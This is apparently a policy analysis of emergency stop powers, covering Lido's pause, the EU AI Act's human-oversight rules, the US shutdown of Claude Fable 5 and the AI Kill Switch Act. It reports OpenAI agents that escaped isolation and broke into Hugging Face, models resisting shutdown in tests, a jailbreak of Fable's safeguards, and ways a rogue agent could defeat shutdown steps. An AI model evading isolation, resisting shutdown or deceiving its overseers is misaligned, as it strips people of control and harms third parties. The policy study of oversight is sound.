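An expiring stop limits sabotage only if the saboteur can't impose it again. Lido's rule that each use cancels the power is the strictest way to prevent this, though a committee responsible for several contracts can still pause each of them once. But an attacker who can provoke a false alarm can use up the protection and strike after the pause ends. Lido's 21-day pause gives token holders enough time to reappoint the committee first, even if they need two votes, but somebody has to notice the need and organise the vote.

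Some stops do all their damage before they expire. If the ransomware gang would notice the agents and move its servers within six hours, a one-day pause does as much damage as a permanent one, and a corrupt official can choose the worst moment to impose it. A shorter pause helps only if colleagues can check the alarm in that time. The problem is milder for Lido's users because their ether is still there after a 21-day pause, but someone who needed it to repay a loan may have lost the collateral.

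A danger can also outlast the pause. If too few token holders vote, Lido's withdrawals reopen with the bug still in the program, on a public date that thieves can plan around. In the Arbitrum case, an expiring freeze would have returned $71 million to the thief. A lapsing permission works better here, because a chip without a licence stays off until somebody decides otherwise. Optimism has the whole council decide on extensions, rather than the deputy who may have started the pause. This lets a stop last as long as the danger, provided the people who can extend it are paying attention.

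Renewal can become a habit, however. Besides the pause, Lido has emergency committees that can take over its decision-making in a crisis. Declaring an emergency takes four of seven members, and acting on it takes five of seven. Lido designed these powers to be temporary, and they were due to expire on 20 June 2026. *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping them until June 2027, with the same members and thresholds.

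## Two people to confirm, one to stop: biometric identification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, two people must confirm a match from a *remote biometric identification* system before anyone acts on it, but one person can reject the match or halt the system. These systems identify people at a distance by comparing their faces, voices or gait with a database. In a typical system, cameras in a railway station compare each passer-by with a watch list and send an alert when a face resembles one on it. Police who search live footage in public places also need permission from a court or another independent authority.

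The two-person rule doesn't apply until December 2027, however, and national laws may exempt the police from it.

### Two confirmations and a stop button

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. It bars an organisation that uses remote biometric identification from taking any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Action" is broad, so a stadium would need two people to confirm a match before turning a banned fan away at the gate.

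Recital 73, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, makes the rule easy to follow. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate checks can be enough. But a log of two clicks on "confirm" doesn't show whether the second person studied the face or only glanced at a colleague's answer.

Article 14 also doesn't specify what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 0.1 chance of confirming a false match. Two fixed reviewers would both confirm it with probability 0.01. But if a supervisor can respond to a refusal by asking others until any two of five colleagues confirm the match, the probability rises to 0.08, close to the 0.1 for a single reviewer. A deployer (the Act's term for the organisation using the system) can prevent this by treating the first refusal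 as final. As with two-of-two sensors in a refinery, the drawback is that requiring both reviewers to agree will miss more true matches than relying on one.

Stopping takes fewer people. The supplier must design the system so that its overseers can disregard or reverse any output, and can halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act requires this only "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not specify how many people it should take, but it does not require an overseer to get a second person's agreement.

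A safe state is harder to define for face-matching software than for a factory machine. Switching off the comparison prevents new alerts, but officers may already have an earlier alert on their phones and be walking towards the wrong person. A safe halt would therefore also have to withdraw the alerts that nobody has acted on yet.

### The exception for police and borders

The two-person rule applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. *Recital 73* justifies this exception only by the "specificities" of these areas.

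*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that private organisations looking for criminals on their own behalf come under the high-risk rules. So in a country that used the exception, a supermarket would need two people to confirm that a customer was a known shoplifter, while the police could arrest the same customer after one person had checked the match.

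Speed is the best argument for the exception, since a suspect can leave a station in a minute or two. But a second reviewer who is on duty can compare two photographs in seconds. The argument is stronger for a small border post with one officer at night. A narrower exception could cover that case by allowing a brief stop on one confirmation and requiring the second before the officer detains the person any longer.

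Governments may prefer the broad version. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, reported that 23 member states had backed a letter asking the Commission not to let its guidelines on the Act undermine law enforcement capabilities. The request, as reported, covered biometric identification among other uses and did not single out the two-person rule.

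### What applies now

Article 14, including the two-person rule and the stop button, was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed it to 2 December 2027. The deployer's duties in Article 26 apply from the same date. The restrictions on live police searches in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025.

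Systems installed before the deadline and intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a police force that installs cameras in November 2027 could use them for almost three years without a second reviewer, unless it significantly changes their design. A private system installed before the deadline falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a shopping centre that leaves its system alone might never need a second reviewer.

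### Permission to search live footage

Article 5 bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding people suspected or convicted of serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A court or an independent administrative authority must then authorise each use in advance, and must be satisfied that the search is necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people it targets.

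In an urgent case, the police may start without permission if they request it within 24 hours. Recital 35 limits this to situations where getting permission beforehand is "effectively and objectively impossible", and says the police should explain why they didn't ask earlier. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

The police must request approval within 24 hours of starting, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the answer and doesn't require the police to switch the system off while they wait. If they start at 6 p.m. on Friday, apply on Saturday afternoon and hear from a judge at 10 a.m. on Monday, the cameras may have run for 64 hours without approval. National law can be stricter. For example, it could make an emergency permission lapse after 24 hours unless a judge had confirmed it. The search would then stop if no judge answered, just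 as an AI chip stops if nobody renews its licence.

Deleting the data can't undo an arrest made on the first evening, and Article 5 leaves the arrest to national law. Deletion might even hurt someone the system misidentified, if the deleted results were the best evidence of the mistake.

Sweden has filled in these rules with a law in force since 1 July 2026. Its police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court to use real-time facial recognition, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. In urgent cases they can start without a permit and apply for one within 24 hours. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* gives examples of urgency, including a risk that the person will commit more crimes or leave the country. These are reasons why waiting would be harmful, which is a looser test than whether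 it was impossible to ask first.

The prosecutor's role also raises a question about independence. In *Prokuratuur*, an Estonian case from 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation isn't independent enough to authorise access to phone data. The ruling may not apply to facial recognition, but its reasoning does: someone trying to solve the case has a motive to approve the search.

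Prior permission also depends on governments respecting the ban. The digital rights group EDRi argues in its *Legal analysis* that Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the ban.

A separate rule covers searches of recorded footage for a particular suspect or convict. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives police 48 hours to request authorisation if they haven't obtained it in advance, and again requires them to stop the search and delete its data if the request is refused. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. This rule also doesn't apply until December 2027.

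### One match, from camera to arrest

Suppose all these provisions are in force in a country that has kept the two-person rule, and its police are looking for an armed robber. A judge allows them to search for him at one station for three days. On the second day a camera flags a passenger. Two reviewers confirm the match, and an officer on the platform stops the passenger, checks his papers and arrests him.

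| Step | Who can approve it | Who can stop it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing live police searches at all | The national parliament | The parliament, by passing no law | February 2025 |
| Searching for this man at this station | A court or independent authority | The same body, by refusing | February 2025 |
| Running the cameras | Nobody further | An overseer with the stop button, or the police force by suspending use | December 2027 |
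| Acting on the match | Two reviewers | Either reviewer, if a refusal is final | December 2027 |
| Arresting the passenger | The officer, under national law | The officer | National law, plus the ban on relying solely on a match (February 2025) |

The judge decides whether the search is justified without ever seeing the passenger's face. The reviewers, who do see it, have no say on whether three days was too long. An unlawful search can therefore still produce a correct match, and the wrong man can be arrested after a lawful one.

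The requirement in the fourth row does not apply until December 2027. Until then, Article 5's rule still applies: no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may rest solely on the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum gives arresting someone on a match alone as an example of what this forbids. A check by one person might satisfy the rule, and stopping someone to ask for papers might not count as a decision with that effect.

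The officer on the platform may be the most useful reviewer, because he can look at the person while the other two look at the same blurred still. Recital 73 doesn't rule out counting him as one of the two people who must confirm the match, provided he compares the faces before he acts.

### Does a second reviewer catch mistakes?

The best evidence that a second person can catch the first person's errors comes from fingerprints. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1 per cent of comparisons between different people's prints, and missed 7.5 per cent of true matches. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examination would have caught every one, along with most of the missed matches.

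Those examiners worked alone, without knowing one another's answers. A reviewer who sees an earlier answer is less useful. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), several hundred volunteers rated how similar two faces were, some after seeing a decision that the faces did or didn't match. Seeing a decision shifted their ratings towards it, by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. A second reviewer who knows that the software and a colleague have both found a match is therefore under pressure from both to agree.

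After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI computer search returned twenty candidates for a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American lawyer. Two colleagues and an expert appointed for the defence agreed, so the match nominally had four confirmations, twice as many as the AI Act would require. But the second examiner had known that the first had declared a match, which was normal FBI practice at the time. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police traced the print to somebody else.

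A second person also doesn't reliably prevent *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong computer instruction that other instruments contradicted. A reviewer who confirms a false match makes the same error, and training about automation bias reduced it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and on this evidence that requirement could matter more than a second reviewer. However, it is hard to enforce because, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out, there is no clear standard for when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

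Reviewers also need to be good at comparing faces, which most people are not. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a target among candidates picked out by a passport-screening system. Participants were wrong more than half the time for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. "Necessary competence" therefore has to mean more than experience.

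Human review removed some errors in London's early police trials. The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) analysed 42 matches. Staff rejected 16 and sent officers after the other 26 people. Officers lost four in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 had been wrongly matched.

The software has improved much since then. For the year to September 2025, the same force reported about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. Suppose a reviewer confirms half of all false alerts and wrongly rejects one true alert in twenty. With one reviewer, the police would stop five innocent people a year. A second, independent reviewer would spare two or three of them but reject about 95 more true alerts. This trade-off is a serious argument against the two-person rule for brief street checks. The argument is weaker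 for arrests, which do much more harm to an innocent person, and for private systems, which may be less accurate than a large police force's.

### Who may halt the system, and who may restart it

Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The deployer must then inform the supplier and the national regulator without undue delay. Because a possible risk is enough, a police force that learned its software often confused people of one ethnic group would have to suspend it without waiting for a wrongful arrest.

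According to the European Commission's text, the deploying organisation must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, but is otherwise free to organise the work. It could let every reviewer press the stop button, or only a shift supervisor. An overseer with real authority presumably needs no permission to press it, but Articles 14 and 26 do not prevent a commander from cancelling the stop a minute later.

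Article 14 also doesn't specify what evidence justifies pressing the button, so a reviewer who has seen three bad matches in an hour has to guess whether that is enough. The Commission may eventually clarify this. According to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidance covered only which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on compliance was to follow.

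These gaps may matter more than the button's design. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept. For informational, economic and societal harms, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, rather than the technical means. Incidents that somebody stopped early may never have reached the data, so the 80 per cent figure is probably too high for AI failures in general.

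The Act regulates restarting the least. If a court refuses permission for a live search, the police would need a new authorisation to resume it. But after a reviewer presses the stop button, no rule requires anyone to find the fault before restarting. The machinery standards at least require a deliberate reset and a separate start command. After a suspension under Article 26(5), the deployer has to tell the regulator what went wrong but doesn't have to wait for a reply. The police commander who wanted the search can therefore decide alone that the system is fit to use again.

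## Government orders to shut down AI models

A government order to an AI company can cut off every user of a popular model, whereas the stop button required by the EU AI Act lets a reviewer halt only one face-matching system. The United States issued such an order in June 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, so the government used export controls, which normally limit what companies may supply to foreigners. Lawmakers have since proposed powers specifically for shutting down models. One bill would let a single official stop a model but has no rule for restoring it.

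### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. If a request might help a cyberattack, Fable's safeguards sent it to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

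Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Fears of unauthorised Chinese access reportedly contributed too (Nolan, 2026). Early on Friday 12 June officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

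The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Arbitrum's council, by contrast, could freeze one thief's address without affecting anyone else's money. An official who wants a narrow stop needs to ask first whether the company can carry one out.

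Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific security concern. The company understood the problem to be a single narrow "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. This one essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that recalling models for faults this small would halt almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

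Later tests supported the technical part of this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write code to exploit the one that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the research.

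A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the report as an isolated finding, and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the fault or paused access itself. That criticism is fair for the first few hours, when nobody outside Amazon could be sure how serious the flaw was. A pause of a day or two while specialists looked at the report would have been far less disruptive than the nineteen days that followed. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House needs the power to demand this, but that there had been no real jailbreak.

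### Who had to approve the return

A letter from one department was enough to stop the models, but bringing them back took more people. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for a set of American organisations. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that several agencies had decided Fable could safely return, but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July.

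Restarting the model apparently required approval from every agency with an interest. Such a rule can cause delay even when no agency is obstructive. If five agencies each have a 90 per cent chance of clearing a safe model in a given week, the chance that all five clear it that week is only 59 per cent. Any one of them could also have held out for a concession unrelated to the flaw.

Fable's first release had needed no government approval. Perez points out that an executive order earlier that month had expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models. After the shutdown, though, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would now have to go through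 the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". By using its power to stop a model, the government had thus gained power over which models could be released. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without such an order, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the request rested on voluntary agreements.

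The return included a repair, which many restart rules don't require. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Users may therefore face lasting disruption from a change that closed a gap of almost no use to attackers.

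### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored their test worked. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

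It was therefore the victim that stopped the attack, which it could do only on its own systems. If the agents had moved to another company, that company would have had to notice them too.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It stopped all training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the second pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

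These pauses were less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable. A company can save a half-trained model and continue later, and customers who have never had access to a model don't lose anything when its training stops. OpenAI also knew its own systems and could stop a whole category of work without proving to a court or a rival that the work was dangerous.

Thirty-five seconds isn't directly comparable to the four and a half hours between the Commerce Department's letter and the loss of Fable. People probably spent most of that Friday arguing about whether to stop, and a faster switch wouldn't have shortened the argument. It wouldn't have helped much in July either, because OpenAI took four days to discover that the agents were its own, and nobody can carry out a halt order without knowing which job to halt.

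A company that pauses its own AI work can also resume it. OpenAI's new reviews set a threshold for starting each stage of a model's life, but the reviewers work for a company whose rivals are still training models. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints across companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez observes that such plans govern how fast companies build new systems but do not settle who may stop a system already running.

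### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a model.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would revise these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down entirely. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers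 to an earlier version.

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
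- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires harm. The Secretary could therefore act before a disaster if a model had begun to hide what it was doing, but a credible warning that a model was about to misbehave would not be enough. One of the bill's supporters said it would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. The bill uses almost those words in its section on the milder steps, but not in its clause on emergency orders.

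Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither has to agree, so the stop threshold is one person. The Secretary does not have to consult the Secretary of Defense, whose department had to clear Fable's return and whose forces may depend on the model. The order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy of such incident", but that clause does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm the stop would do, for example to a hospital that uses the model. The Secretary's department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but it writes those long before any particular emergency.

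The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the records of its activity, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has obeyed, which the department then checks. These requirements are sensible. In a legal survey, Perez found no existing instrument that fully specified what a company must preserve after a stop.

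A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill doesn't prevent the court from suspending the order while considering the case, but sets no deadline for the judges.

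An unanswered appeal therefore leaves the shutdown in force, just as inaction favoured the stop under the Iran snapback. This is a reasonable default when a model has escaped control, but a poor one when the order is mistaken, because the official who made the mistake can reject the appeal by ignoring it.

The order has no expiry date, and the bill has no rule for restarting a model. If the bill had been law in June and had applied to Fable, Anthropic would have had to petition by 14 June and would have received any answer by 19 June. It announced its new classifier on 30 June, 16 days after the petition deadline. The company could have gone to court until 11 August, but a court would normally consider whether the order was lawful when the Secretary issued it. A company that had since repaired its model would depend on the Secretary choosing to lift the order. By contrast, the Environmental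 Protection Agency's emergency orders against industrial plants lapse after at most sixty days.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. If its model earned more than $7.3 billion a year, the company might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to shut the model down, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene. Another clause excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects them within 30 days of finding the defect, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might escape a penalty by repairing it in that time.

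By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Would it have covered the incidents that inspired it?

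*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face and the shutdown of Fable, and said the bill addressed the problems they had caused. The bill, read literally, might not have applied to either event.

| Condition in the bill | Attack on Hugging Face | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The company earned $500 million from the system in the previous year | Doubtful, because OpenAI had not released the model | Doubtful, because Fable was three days old |
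| The incident happened outside structured testing | Disputed, because it began in a test and spread beyond it | Disputed, because researchers were probing the safeguards |
| It was one of the four kinds | Probably a loss of control | Apparently not |

Broadband Breakfast pointed out the first two problems in the Hugging Face case. The government would have a good reply to the second. The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents roaming the internet are no longer in one. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so a company with good lawyers could prolong a dispute over the term until the emergency was over.

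The revenue test is harder to explain. Companies and governments know least about new models, and no new model can have earned anything in the previous year. The Secretary might read "technology" to mean a company's whole family of models, or change the definition by rule. It would be simpler for Congress to apply the test to the company's total income from AI.

Fable's case shows a disagreement about what the shutdown power is for. Amazon's researchers got the model to do something its safeguards should have prevented, but the model didn't pursue a goal of its own or conceal anything. Any danger came from people who might copy the technique. A bill aimed at runaway AI doesn't naturally cover human misuse, so a government worried about misuse would probably use export controls again, without the bill's petition, report to Congress or route to court.

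### California and the other proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean alongside Lieu's as attempts to require kill switches. They note that only some of the proposals would also let officials order a company to use one. If a law merely requires the switch to exist, the company keeps sole authority over its use and the government can only ask, as it did with GPT-5.6.

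California has moved towards giving officials the power to shut down AI models. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He revived the idea on 18 September 2026 in an order telling state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). On 7 December state lawmakers introduced bills to ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving systems (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark'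 AI bills*, 2026).

Under the November plan, officials could stop systems "they deem dangerous", in the words of Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This condition is looser than requiring a covered incident. It would have applied to Fable and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it would also apply to a model that had done nothing wrong but worried an official. A law based on the plan could narrow the condition.

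California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian. A state order to turn off a model at its source would affect users everywhere. Even an order limited to Californians might lead a company to withdraw the model more widely, as Anthropic did when it couldn't sort its users by nationality. Sorting users by location is easier than sorting them by nationality, but it isn't perfect.

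If other states copied California, many more people would have the authority to order a shutdown. If each of the fifty states independently had a 2 per cent chance per year of ordering a mistaken shutdown, the chance of at least one such order in a given year would be 64 per cent. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, with governors in place of officials. Lieu made a similar appeal to the industry when he asked whether it wanted the federal government or fifty states to do the job. The companies' answer may depend on what else a federal law would give them. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Broadband Breakfast's description of it doesn't mention shutdown orders. According to a later summary, planned changes to the bill would keep state laws that protect people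 more than the federal one does.

The opposite risk is that the federal government fails to stop a model when it should. Giving states the power to stop it too is useful if federal officials are slow, badly informed or friendly with the company. If a federal official would miss one in five necessary stops and a state official would independently miss one in three, both would miss only one in fifteen. A compromise would let a state stop a model for a few days but require a federal decision for any longer stop.

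### One decision-maker or several

Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" in June, and wanted the government to have a clear authority and process. There is a good case for giving that authority to one person. In an emergency, a company has to know whose order is binding. If the Secretary wrongly stops a model or fails to stop one, Congress knows whom to question. When several agencies share a decision, as they did over Fable's return, each can blame the others for a mistake or a delay.

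The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut models down. The poll is better evidence of support for that ability than of whether voters want one member of the cabinet to control it.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in *Lawfare*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The events of June show the danger of political misuse. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent order on cybersecurity, and the article, *They screwed us* (2026), traced the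 shutdown largely to personality clashes.

None of this proves that officials acted in bad faith. The complaint came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic's success, and other companies called as well. But a company reading the news that weekend could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to quarrel with the White House, and an unnamed person told Axios that this would be the ultimate effect. The power to shut down a company's best product can discourage it from opposing the government politically, even if officials never use that power.

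A company could also use a shutdown order to hurt a competitor. Amazon's report set off the events that shut Fable down about a day later. A rival could look for a minor flaw, describe it alarmingly and take it to an official who had no time to check, and this could work even if the official were honest. A foreign intelligence service could try the same thing, or steal the credentials needed to send a false order. A switch is more useful to an attacker if it works faster and controls more models, so a system that can stop a company's models within seconds needs to be protected at least as well as the models themselves.

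Requiring a second signature could improve shutdown decisions if any two of the three officials named in the bill could give the order. Suppose each official independently has a one in ten chance of backing a wrongful shutdown and a nine in ten chance of backing a needed one. If the Secretary decides alone, those are also the chances that the shutdown happens. If any two could give the order, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would fall to 2.8 per cent and the chance of a needed one would rise to 97 per cent. Needed shutdowns become more likely because the other two officials can act when the Secretary won't.

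The calculation assumes that the three officials judge independently, but they all work for the President. Suppose that in 8 per cent of cases the President wants a wrongful shutdown and all three go along, and that each official's overall chance of backing one is still 10 per cent. Requiring two of them to agree then reduces the chance of a wrongful shutdown only from 10 per cent to about 8. A second cabinet signature protects against one official's error or corruption, but it does almost nothing to stop a President from acting on a grudge.

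Someone outside the administration has to provide that protection, and a court is the obvious choice. Judges are too slow to approve the first order in an emergency, so the Secretary could be allowed to order a seven-day stop alone, giving written reasons, but need a judge's approval to extend it. If a mistaken order would otherwise last nineteen days, as Fable's did, and the judge caught nine in ten of the mistakes, the average mistaken stop would last about eight days. But judges also make mistakes. If they rejected one in twenty sound orders, a dangerous model would return after a week in those cases, and the week's delay may not make up for that. Extending the stop while the government appeals would reduce the danger.

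Perez argues that a law on stopping AI has to settle what evidence justifies a stop, who may contest it and who is responsible if it comes too late or turns out to be wrong. The bill is strongest on who may contest a stop. Requiring the government to give written reasons would help with the other two questions. In June, that requirement would have forced the government to explain, before a judge if necessary, why Fable was more dangerous than other models that could do the same thing.

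### When the company can't stop the model

A shutdown order works only if the company can carry it out. Perez's study of past incidents gives some reason to doubt this, since most of the harmful systems were never stopped. For most kinds of harm, people lacked the authority to act, but for physical harm and for AI agents, they mostly lacked the technical means. A new law could therefore authorize officials to stop an agent that nobody has the technical means to stop.

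The two language models came from different laboratories and classified the incidents separately, using rules Perez had fixed in advance, so the result is less likely to come from one model's quirks. Both models could still make the same mistake, especially where the account of an incident doesn't record whether anybody intervened. Some harms also happen instantly, such as when someone reads a false statement, and no stop power would have prevented them. The findings are therefore better evidence about which kinds of system lack a working stop than about how many disasters one would prevent.

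Models have also resisted shutdown in tests, so an order may have to work against the system as well as through the company.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off the electricity to a rogue AI quickly. It describes six steps of increasing severity. The company first has to notice the problem. It can then disconnect the system from the network and cancel its passwords, or shut down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can shut down the building. After that, the government can try to make internet companies cut the connections, and finally to have the building disconnected from the power grid.

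Each step can fail. The agent may hold passwords that nobody knows about, or copies of it may be running on machines the developer doesn't control. The data centre's operator may refuse, and a court order would take time. Cutting off the internet means reaching many private firms, and the agent stays connected if even one is missed. Even cutting grid power, the last step, may do nothing for a while, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Refineries have backup power so that the cooling pumps keep running after a shutdown, but in a data centre it would keep the dangerous agent running.

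These failures may not be independent, because a capable agent could deceive the people who watch it, persuade or threaten those who might shut it down, and break into the system that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues point out that such an agent would try to make every earlier step fail at once, which might otherwise seem to require extraordinary bad luck. Multiplying the small probabilities of each failure, as one can for faulty sensors, would therefore badly understate the risk.

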